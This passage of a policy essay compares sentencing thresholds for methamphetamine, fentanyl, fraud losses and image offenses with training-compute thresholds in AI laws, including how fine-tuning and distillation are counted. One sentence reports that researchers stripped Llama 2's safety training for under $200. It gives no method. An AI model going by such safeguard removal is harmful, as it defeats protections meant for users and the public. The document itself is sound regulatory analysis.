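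In fiscal year 2024, the average sentence was 83 months in methamphetamine mixture cases and 101 months in pure methamphetamine cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing Snapshot*. Testing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the 2022 sample the average weight in pure methamphetamine cases was about twice that in mixture cases.

### Where the numbers came from

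Congress copied the methamphetamine thresholds from those for PCP in 1988, on the advice of the Justice Department, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice of proposed amendments. In 1998 Congress halved them, which brought the thresholds for pure methamphetamine into line with those for crack cocaine.

Crack was a poor model. Its five-year threshold was then 5 grams, against 500 for powder cocaine, and Congress had chosen that 100-to-1 ratio in 1986 without good data on how much more harm a gram of crack did. The dose estimates that Posner used in the LSD case give a rough check. Half a kilogram of crack made about 50,000 doses, and 50 kilograms of powder, which brought a comparable sentence, made between 325,000 and five million. That is 100 doses per gram for crack and between 6.5 and 100 for powder. Equal punishment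 per dose would have required a ratio somewhere between 1-to-1 and 15-to-1. (Someone who thinks a dose of crack is more harmful could defend a higher figure, but would need evidence for the difference.)

In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams, which made the powder-to-crack ratio about 18 to 1. It left the threshold for pure methamphetamine at 5 grams, which it had copied from the old crack threshold.

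### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Caulkins's August 2025 testimony recommends punishing all methamphetamine as mixture, by total weight. Courts can ignore purity, even though it matters, if it varies little. If nearly all samples fall between 85% and 95%, a court that assumes 90% will rarely be far wrong, and most steps in the Drug Quantity Table are much wider than that error. Using total weight also requires less laboratory work and leaves less to dispute at sentencing.

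The harder question is where to set the single threshold. Caulkins estimates that a pure kilogram of methamphetamine supplies about as many regular users for a year as a pure kilogram of powder cocaine (18.7 and 15.9 respectively, using 2016 data). Yet even the mixture thresholds for methamphetamine are a tenth of those for cocaine, which is a good argument for choosing the more lenient threshold.

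A second comparison, with crack, supports it less well. Caulkins estimates that 28 grams of crack is associated with 2.5 to 4.4 times as much harm as 5 grams of methamphetamine, measured by deaths, emergency visits, chronic users and arrests, and concludes that the mixture threshold would still be too harsh relative to crack. But 5 grams is the threshold for pure methamphetamine. The mixture threshold is 50 grams, and by the same estimates that amount does two to four times as much harm as 28 grams of crack. The amount of methamphetamine that does about as much harm as 28 grams of crack would be 12 to 22 grams, which is between the two existing thresholds.

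In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission published two options. The first would remove the purity distinction from the guidelines and apply one set of thresholds to all methamphetamine. The Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Drug Offenses*, a set of slides for public comment, gives simulated effects for four possible thresholds.

| Single line set at the level of | People affected | Their average sentence, before and after | Federal prison population after five years |
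|---|---|---|---|
| Pure methamphetamine | 2,600 | 87 → 128 months | +1,385 |
| Crack cocaine | 4,502 | 103 → 86 months | −1,327 |
| Methamphetamine mixture | 3,897 | 110 → 78 months | −2,241 |
| Powder cocaine | 6,286 | 102 → 59 months | −7,469 |

All four lines would end the disparity that comes from uneven testing, so fairness between defendants doesn't help much in choosing among them. The choice depends on how severe the penalties should be. The published proposal listed fentanyl's thresholds as an alternative, rather than powder cocaine's. Fentanyl's thresholds lie between those for crack and those for mixtures, so their effect would presumably fall between the two as well.

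The second option would have replaced purity with facts about the defendant's conduct. Every case would start at the crack thresholds. Aggravating facts, such as a weapon or a leading role, would move it to the stricter thresholds for pure methamphetamine, and mitigating facts, such as a minor role or coercion by a partner, would move it to the more lenient thresholds for mixture. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's data briefing, *2026 Proposed Amendment on Drug Offenses* (2026), shows that the effect would depend heavily on how many facts the rule required. If one were enough, no case would stay at the crack thresholds, because the absence of certain enhancements counts as a mitigating fact and their presence as an aggravating one. About 950 people sentenced for mixture would move to the pure methamphetamine thresholds, and about 3,000 sentenced for pure methamphetamine or Ice would move to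 the mixture thresholds. If the rule required three facts, more than 80% of cases would stay at the crack thresholds.

The Commission adopted neither option. According to the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026), the only drug amendment put to a vote on April 16, 2026 implemented the HALT Fentanyl Act, a 2025 law on chemical relatives of fentanyl. No commissioner moved to change the purity rule, and none explained why it was left unchanged. Amendments need four votes and there were five voting members, so two opponents could have blocked one. An earlier purity proposal also went without a vote in 2025, according to Filter's *Feds Seek Public Comment on Meth Sentencing, Untouched for Decades*.

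The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* also does not list purity as a topic, though the Commission plans a general evaluation of the guidelines that could cover it. The 10-to-1 rule remains in place for now. Many judges already sentence below it. Fewer than a third of methamphetamine sentences in fiscal year 2024 fell within the guideline range, although many of the reductions were due to cooperation with prosecutors or government requests.

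As in Neal, a guideline amendment would have had a limited effect because the statute would still have set a ten-year minimum at 50 grams of pure methamphetamine. In fiscal year 2022, almost half of the people sentenced for trafficking only methamphetamine had a conviction that carried a ten-year minimum.

### Potency and fentanyl

Potency is the amount of effect a given quantity of a drug produces. A gram of a more potent drug holds more doses, so a threshold in grams can miss serious cases. Caulkins puts the fentanyl in a typical counterfeit pill at about 2 milligrams, which makes 500 pills per gram. Posner's figures for heroin imply 100 to 200 doses per gram. A gram of fentanyl therefore holds 2.5 to 5 times as many doses as a gram of heroin, while the statute treats it as 2.5 times as serious, with thresholds of 40 grams for fentanyl and 100 for heroin. This suggests that Congress set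 the fentanyl threshold at the lenient end of that range, though the comparison is rough because Posner's sources date from the 1980s and a pill is not always one dose.

Concentration makes a bigger difference. A pill weighs about 120 milligrams, less than 2% of which is fentanyl. The average purity of seized powder is almost always at least 10% and rose well above 20% in mid-2023. The statute counts total weight, so each of the following seizures just reaches the five-year minimum.

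| 40 grams seized as | Fentanyl it contains | Pills that fentanyl could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pills | 0.67 g | 333 |
| Powder, 10% pure | 4 g | 2,000 |
| Powder, 20% pure | 8 g | 4,000 |
| Nearly pure powder | 40 g | 20,000 |

Caulkins describes two imaginary dealers who each order an ounce of nearly pure powder to press into pills. Police arrest one before the powder is pressed, with 28.35 grams, which gives level 20. They arrest the other a few hours later with 14,175 pills, which weigh 1.7 kilograms and give level 32. For a person with little or no record, the recommended range rises from 33–41 months to 121–151 months. The first dealer's powder also weighs too little to trigger any mandatory minimum, while the second's pills weigh far more than the threshold for the ten-year minimum. Filler adds weight here as blotter paper did in Chapman's case, but the result is more dangerous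 because the lighter penalty goes to whoever holds the concentrated supply.

Pure weight wouldn't necessarily be a better measure of harm, though. Caulkins acknowledges that pills may be more dangerous per milligram, because people who have never used opioids, and so have no tolerance, can be tempted to try them, while buyers of powder tend to be experienced. Adulterants could also make a weaker product more harmful.

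Drug penalties do not closely follow overdose risk. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the average sentence in fiscal year 2024 was 96 months for methamphetamine and 76 months for fentanyl, and courts sentenced about twice as many people for methamphetamine. Yet over a five-year period, fentanyl and its analogues accounted for 80% of the overdoses in federal trafficking cases, and methamphetamine for 1%. Federal case files probably understate the harm methamphetamine does. Tennyson and colleagues cite national data showing 32,537 overdose deaths in 2021 that involved stimulants of its type, though some of those deaths also involved opioids.

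### Weight and role

Congress used drug weight to identify managers and heads of organizations. Tennyson and colleagues tested this approach by reading court records and classifying each person in their sample by the most serious role that person had performed. The six most common roles follow.

| Role | Share of sample | Average weight | Owned the drugs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level supplier | 13.9% | 10.1 kg | Yes |
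| Wholesaler | 36.6% | 0.5 kg | Yes |
| Street-level dealer | 12.3% | 0.1 kg | Yes |
| Courier | 23.4% | 21.3 kg | No |
| Broker | 4.1% | 12.8 kg | No |
| Low-level employee | 5.6% | 7.5 kg | No |

Weight tracks a person's role in the trade, as Congress hoped, but only among people who owned the drugs. On average, high-level suppliers had about 20 times as much as wholesalers, who had more than four times as much as street dealers. For people who did not own the drugs, weight shows only the size of the shipment, and the average courier had twice as much as the average high-level supplier. A few huge loads pull these averages up; the mean for the whole sample was 8.8 kilograms, while the median was 635 grams. Adding purity makes the ranking worse, because the stricter threshold for pure methamphetamine falls more heavily on couriers. They were 31.3% of the people sentenced for pure methamphetamine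 and only 13.5% of those sentenced for mixture.

The guidelines correct for some of this by lowering the offense level for people with minor roles. Almost a quarter of methamphetamine defendants received that reduction. The reduction does not lower statutory minimums, though the safety valve can exempt some couriers from them.

One reasonable defense of sentencing by weight does not depend on the offender's rank. A kilogram supplies the same number of users whoever transports it, and the majority in *Chapman* read the 1986 law as an attempt to punish large volumes "at any level." On that view, a courier's long sentence is not a mistake. The view is harder to defend when the owner could easily have replaced the courier, since the shipment would probably have gone ahead with another driver.

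Weight also protects equal treatment better than role does. Police had seized drugs in 91.9% of the sampled cases, so the court had something to weigh. Role depends on statements, intercepted calls and what a defendant admits, and two judges may read the same file differently. But weight protects equal treatment less when there is less agreement about what to weigh, and the uneven testing of methamphetamine shows that large disparities can arise before a judge is involved.

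The ten-year threshold for pure methamphetamine has become very low, even as a rough sign of commitment. At the prices Caulkins collected from law enforcement, methamphetamine sold by the ounce costs about $11 a gram, so enough powder to contain the threshold amount, 50 grams of the pure drug, costs less than $600. The ten-year quantity costs about $9,000 for crack at its ounce price and about $106,000 for powder cocaine at its kilogram price. Congress attached the same minimum sentence to all three quantities and meant it for people at the top of the drug trade, but high-level suppliers and organizers made up only 14% of the 2022 sample.

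## How sentencing systems have tried to correct their tables

Methamphetamine purity and image counts stopped distinguishing serious cases from ordinary ones years ago, but courts must still use them in their calculations. The Sentencing Commission can change the numbers it controls, judges can sentence outside the recommended range, and Congress can rewrite a table or let the Commission do so. Courts in England and Wales grade image offenses without a table of counts.

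### Adjusting the fraud table for inflation

The easiest repair is to raise the thresholds, which the Commission can do alone. Guideline §2B1.1, which covers theft and fraud, adds levels according to the loss in dollars. Its table has 16 tiers, from no increase to 30 levels. On April 16, 2026, the Commission voted to raise every threshold for the first time since 2015. The vote was unanimous (Bishop 2026, *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*), and the changes were to take effect on November 1, 2026, unless Congress intervened.

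| Levels added | Loss above (2015 table) | Loss above (2026 table) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,500 | $9,000 | 38% |
| 8 | $95,000 | $150,000 | 58% |
| 10 | $150,000 | $200,000 | 33% |
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 | 36% |
| 30 | $550 million | $750 million | 36% |

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), it took $1.36 in 2025 to buy what a dollar bought in 2014. Inflation had made the unadjusted table harsher every year without anyone deciding that it should be. By 2025, the $6,500 threshold was worth only about $4,800 in 2014 money. The Commission multiplied each threshold by 1.36 and rounded the result.

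The rounding has a large effect. Multiplying $95,000 by 1.36 gives $129,200, but the Commission rounds amounts above $100,000 to the nearest $50,000, so the threshold became $150,000. A person who caused a $140,000 loss therefore gets two levels fewer, whereas exact indexing would have left that person's level unchanged.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026) estimates that the new thresholds would have changed 1,209 of 5,236 sentences under the fraud guideline in fiscal year 2024, or 23%, and cut the average sentence in those cases from 35 months to 28. Most other losses presumably would have stayed within the same tier.

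Adjusting once a decade also makes the date of sentencing matter. Courts generally apply the guidelines in force on that date, and *Inflation as Good News*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that this gave defense lawyers a reason to ask for a hearing after November 1. A $600,000 loss adds 14 levels under the old table and 12 under the new one. Smaller, annual adjustments would make the date matter for fewer defendants.

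The Commission had also proposed cutting the table's 16 tiers to eight, but it put off the proposal without a vote. The law firm Steptoe (2026) says the change was meant to simplify the table and reduce disputes over facts. Bishop reports that this change and the inflation adjustment together would have affected 66% of the people sentenced under the relevant guidelines. Wider tiers would leave lawyers fewer thresholds to dispute, but each threshold would have a larger effect on the sentence. If eight tiers still ran from 0 to 30 levels, the average step would be just over four levels instead of two. For a person with little or no criminal record, four levels can raise the bottom of the sentencing range from 63 months to 97.

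### Why images and purity have no price index

Indexing works for dollars because inflation reduces the value of every dollar, and a government agency measures by how much. The Commission said it made the change because the same loss now reflects somewhat less harm and culpability than it did in 2014. Multiplying each threshold by 1.36 roughly restores its original meaning.

An image index would need an exchange rate between images in 2003 and images today, and the rate depends on what the count stands for. If it stands for harm to the children shown, the rate is one to one and the thresholds should stay where they are. If it stands for the offender's effort, the threshold has to rise as the effort per image, *c*, falls:

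*T*(new) = *T*(old) × *c*(old) / *c*(new)

If collecting an image now takes a thousandth of the effort it took in 2003, the 600-image step should move to 600,000, and it would rise without limit as the effort approached zero. No agency measures that effort, and even if one did, a count that stands for both harm and effort would need two thresholds.

The Commission could instead set the top step relative to other defendants, for example by moving it each year so that only a tenth of them reach it. The table would distinguish between defendants again, but each sentence would depend partly on how much everyone else had collected, which is hard to defend as a measure of guilt.

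A purity threshold can't keep rising because purity stops at 100%. The median purity of tested methamphetamine is already 98%, so a higher threshold would separate people by only a percentage point or two, too small a difference to indicate much about their place in the trade.

### Letting judges disagree with the table

When the guidelines became advisory in 2005, it was unclear whether judges could sentence below the range just because they thought the guideline was wrong. The Supreme Court decided that question in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007). Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty to dealing crack and powder cocaine and to a gun offense. The guidelines recommended 228 to 270 months, but would have recommended 97 to 106 if all the cocaine had been powder. The trial judge thought the crack penalties were disproportionate and sentenced him to 180 months.

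An appeals court ruled that judges could not sentence outside the guideline range because they disagreed with the crack-to-powder ratio. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in her opinion that the Commission had taken the ratio from the 1986 statute instead of developing it from sentencing data and experience, as it normally would. A judge could therefore find the crack guideline too harsh even in an ordinary case. But judges still could not go below a mandatory minimum, and Kimbrough's 180 months was already the lowest sentence the statutes allowed.

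The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took a similar view of the image guideline in *United States v. Dorvee* (2010). Justin Dorvee had received close to the 20-year maximum for distributing child pornography. The judges noted that the range would be lower, 151 to 188 months, for an adult who contacts a 12-year-old online, persuades the child to cross state lines and then repeatedly abuses the child. They objected that the guideline's enhancements apply in nearly every case, which pushes an ordinary defendant's range close to the maximum and leaves little room for longer sentences in worse cases. They threw out the sentence and told trial judges to apply the guideline with great care.

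Other appeals courts have been less willing to discount the guideline. In *United States v. Bistline* (2012), the Sixth Circuit rejected a sentence of one night in a courthouse lockup for a man whose guideline range was 63 to 78 months. In *Dorvee*, Congress's role in writing the guideline had been a reason to trust it less. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Congress had the right to set sentencing policy, so a judge who disagreed with this guideline needed stronger reasons than one who disagreed with the Commission's own work. The Fifth Circuit also declined to follow *Dorvee*.

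The effect of the image table therefore depends on the judge and, to some extent, on the region, which is one reason people with identical calculations received such different sentences. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Kimbrough* that advisory guidelines would produce some variation, and accepted it. Judicial disagreement is the fastest correction because it needs no vote, but judges have to repeat it in every case, and the table remains unchanged for those who prefer to follow it.

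### Replacing the count with other facts

In its 2012 report to Congress, the Commission proposed basing sentences for image offenses on three main factors:

- what a collection contains and how the person gathered, organized and protected it
- how far the person was involved with other offenders, especially in online communities
- whether the person had a history of sexually abusive or predatory conduct

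Volume would still have mattered, but only as one part of the factor on content and collecting behavior.

The Commission's 2021 study indicates how well these factors would distinguish between defendants. In the study, 43.7% of defendants had taken part in an online community, slightly fewer than had another sex offense in their records. Learning that a defendant took part can multiply the probability of another fact about that person by at most 2.3. The limit for the top step of the image table is 1.3, so participation could be more informative. Content would be less useful unless courts graded it finely, because 99.4% of the cases involved images of children who had not reached puberty.

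However, these facts are harder to establish than a count. Police can count the files on a seized device, but they may have to read years of messages to learn about an online community, and evidence of past abuse may be an allegation that no court has tested. Two similar offenders could get different sentences because one investigation was more thorough, as also happens with purity testing.

The Commission couldn't adopt the proposal on its own, because Congress had dictated the image table and several other increases. In 2013 the Justice Department told the Commission that it also thought changes in technology warranted revisions. Congress nevertheless left the table as it was. Judges can consider the three factors when they choose a sentence, but the calculation still starts with the number of images.

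### Grading by kind and role

The Sentencing Council's *Sexual Offences Definitive Guideline*, in force in England and Wales since April 2014, sets starting points for sentences without using numerical steps. A court first decides how serious the images are, from category A (the most serious sexual activity) to category C (indecent images that show no sexual activity), and then whether the offender possessed, distributed or produced them. The combination determines the starting point.

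| Most serious images | Possession | Distribution | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Category B | 26 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
| Category C | Community order | 13 weeks | 18 months |

A community order is a sentence served outside prison. Each starting point has a range around it, such as four to nine years for producing category A images. "High volume" is one of many aggravating factors that can move a sentence within the range or, in some cases, beyond it. Others include involvement in a network that shares images and a large number of different victims, so a court can consider the number of victims separately from the number of files.

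These figures appear to be current. The law firm JD Spicer Zeb dates the latest revision to April 2024 and gives the same starting points for possessing category A and B images. The Court of Appeal quoted the same figures for category C in *R v Alexander Johnston* (2026). The trial judge had treated the defendant as a producer, with a starting point of 18 months, but the appeal judges held that only the possession column applied, where the starting point is a community order. They then went above the top of the range, to a year before mitigation. Their reasons, which did not include the number of images, were that the defendant knew the child, had kept the images for at least 38 years and had broken a promise to destroy them, and that the child was intoxicated in them.

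Under this system, the offender's role can matter far more than the number of images. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* describes *R v Jaycock* (2024), in which a man had digitally placed children's faces on pictures of adults. He had 11 images, barely enough for the lowest step of the US table. The judge treated him as a producer, which made the starting point six years instead of one, and sentenced him to three years and ten months. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, holding that simple downloading counts as possession but that making what is in effect a new image generally counts as production.

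Technology that makes production easy can weaken these categories too. Someone who makes an image with an AI generator would presumably count as a producer. Production once required access to a child, or at least some skill at editing. If it requires only a typed request, people who would previously have downloaded images may move into the most severe column, and courts will be able to infer less about them from that placement.

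Volume can also affect the severity category indirectly. The most serious image usually decides the category, and a larger collection is more likely to include at least one very serious image. Suppose 1% of the images in circulation are category A and a person downloads *n* of them at random. The chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 images, 63% for 100 and 99.8% for 600. The guideline guards against this by letting a court choose a lower category when the worst images are unrepresentative of the offender's conduct, but judges then have to decide what is representative.

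"High volume" has no fixed definition, so its meaning can change as collections grow, but two judges may disagree about whether 2,000 images is a lot. The Sentencing Council, an independent body, can also revise the whole grid after public consultation, although Parliament sets the maximum sentences. The Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2026* (2026), its sixth annual consultation on updates, lists no changes specific to image offenses.

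### Why outdated numbers persist

In the United States, Congress and the Sentencing Commission both set drug quantity thresholds, and the Commission usually follows the numbers in statutes. When it added fentanyl-related substances to its drug table in 2026, it copied the ratios that Congress had chosen. It can depart from a statute, as it did for LSD, but courts then have to weigh the same drugs one way for the statute and another way for the Commission's table.

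Congress can also block the Commission's changes. In 1995 the Commission voted to treat crack and powder cocaine alike in its drug table, but Congress passed a law rejecting the change and took another 15 years to reduce the statutory ratio between the two. Congress can also order longer sentences without reconsidering the rest of a guideline. In a defense law for fiscal year 2026, it directed the Commission to raise sentencing ranges substantially for all offenses involving drones, according to the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's April meeting.

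Raising an image or drug threshold is also politically risky, because it can look lenient to shorten sentences for people whom few voters sympathize with. In March 2022, senators criticized Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a Supreme Court nominee, for sentencing below the guidelines in image cases, although most federal judges did the same. The inflation adjustment avoided much of this problem because it used a neutral formula, so no commissioner had to argue that fraud deserved less punishment than before.

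In another of the 2026 amendments, the U.S. Sentencing Commission made an easy repair by deleting 26 enhancements that courts had not applied in five years. It expects no effect on sentences. Unused enhancements do nothing to distinguish defendants, and the enhancement for using a computer does little, because it applies in nearly every image case. Deleting that one would be a much harder decision because it would lower the recommended range in nearly all of those cases.

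### The case for keeping an imperfect table

Before the sentencing guidelines, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 judges proposed sentences for the same 20 case files. For one extortion case, their answers ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Fixed tables reduced such differences. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% just before the guidelines to 11% in the guidelines' first years. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) found that differences between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory.

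This is good evidence for having a table, and a reason to be wary of abolishing one because some of its numbers are out of date. It is weaker evidence for keeping any particular number. A table can make sentences equal and still make every one too long, or give a courier the same sentence as the owner of the drugs. An outdated table is also likely to restrain judges less, because those who find a range unreasonable go below it and each has to decide how far.

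## What AI laws count when they count training compute

Sentencing courts disagree about whether to count a video as one image and blotter paper as part of a drug. Training compute raises a similar problem. A FLOP is a precise unit, but developers build a model in several stages and often start from another company's work, so lawmakers must decide which operations to count and who is responsible for them.

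### Estimating the total

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP and *N* is the number of parameters. *D* is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those *N* is the number in use.)

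Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 38% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. It trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below both thresholds.

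Hardware records offer a way to check the formula's estimate. Meta reported that training the larger model took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's ran at roughly 41% of that speed. Multiplying these figures gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about a fifth more than the formula gives but falls on the same side of both thresholds.

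The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow an error of 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the EU threshold without knowing it. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method is not critical as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 30% in about ten weeks.

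### The thresholds

The main US and EU thresholds differ in both the number and what goes into the total.

| Rule | Status | Threshold in FLOP | Computing that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Issued 2023, revoked 2025 | 10²⁶ | Training, without further detail |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic data |
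| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10²⁶ | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Introduced July 2026 | 10²⁶ | The original run and later substantial changes |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Framework June 2026, draft bill leaked October 2026 | 10²⁵ | Training, without further detail |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must persuade the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users.

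President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into US policy in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above that level, the results of safety tests and how they protected their models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much, because specialized models may be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

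President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other lawmakers have used its main threshold. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also uses it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). According to the Institute for Law and AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the EU threshold covered the largest models of its time, such as GPT-4. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute, so it covered no known model and was aimed at future ones.

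SB 53 places fairly light duties on developers that cross the threshold. They must publish a basic transparency report on each frontier model they release (MultiState, 2025). Those whose revenue also exceeds a set amount must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This includes the risk of contributing to "the death or serious injury of 50 or more people" or to at least $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

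New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's bill, the RAISE Act, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of about $100 million, and also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The Illinois law, SB 315, is distinctive for requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

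None of the thresholds still in force appears to have changed. The Commission can raise or lower the EU number without new legislation. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must also align those recommendations with any federal definition that suits the purposes of SB 53, so a federal threshold of 10²⁵ could lead California to lower its own.

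In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The 10²⁶ threshold was chosen to be above every model that existed at the time, but it is now about a tenth of what the leading ones use.

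### Anthropic's federal proposal

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and maintain strong security. The government could also block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

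In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

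A lower compute threshold doesn't by itself make a law stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although its threshold is a tenth as high. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. Both bills would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the federal threshold would matter more than any one state's.

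### Who developed a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. Companies often do this with models that others have published. If a law counts all the compute ever used to train a model, a company that contributed a tiny share could become responsible for a frontier model.

SB 53 counts the compute from a model's original training run along with that from later fine-tuning. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively and is large enough to pass the law's revenue test. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) argues that Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service.

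SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Alibaba did the original training, so the most natural reading is that Airbnb has to count only its own work. Even if Alibaba's training counted, the total might be below the threshold. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, but it reported that the largest Qwen3 model it released in April 2025 used 22 billion parameters per token and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of California's threshold. Larger open models could still raise the problem.

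Counting only the training compute a company uses itself creates the opposite problem. Curl points out that firms such as Cursor and Harvey, which build products for programmers and lawyers, could fine-tune a powerful open model and offer one close to the frontier with little oversight. The original developer may be in another country, or may have released the model before anyone knew what it could do.

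Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes it, and a second company fine-tunes it. The amount of fine-tuning that would make the second company responsible varies greatly between methods.

| Method | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Add all computing in the model's history | Any amount |
| A fixed amount for fine-tuning, as in the vetoed SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A third of the original compute, as in the EU guidelines | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
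| Count only the second company's computing, against 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ FLOP |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than any of these amounts. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Only the first method would cover such fine-tuning, and it would also cover thousands of businesses that have no part in frontier research.

The EU's one-third rule is a sensible way to find companies that have in effect built a new model, but it is poor at identifying dangerous modifications. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Such changes can make a model much riskier while adding almost nothing to its training compute, so no practical compute threshold for fine-tuning will cover them.

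Curl suggests that California count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. But whether the law applies would then depend partly on a judgment about what "substantial" means, so some companies would no longer know in advance whether they are covered.

Distillation is harder still to count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. Curl thinks California may need to count the teacher's compute too, since the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with much less training. In the EU, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but that is only a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens for a student to learn from, it would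 use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, because generating text takes only 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training the teacher took almost 50 times as much. A student that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training would be below the EU threshold if only the data generation were added, and far above it if the teacher's training were added too.

### Whether to count later training at all

Heim and Koessler would avoid many of these problems by counting only pre-training, the large initial run on general data. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Fine-tuning added 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Counting it would mean measuring a model again after every modification, often one made by a company that had nothing to do with the original run.

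That was a reasonable position in 2024, but it is harder to defend now. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale." If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each stage, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. SB 53 would cover the model, but a law that applied the same 10²⁶ threshold to pre-training alone would not, because that stage would fall 40% short.

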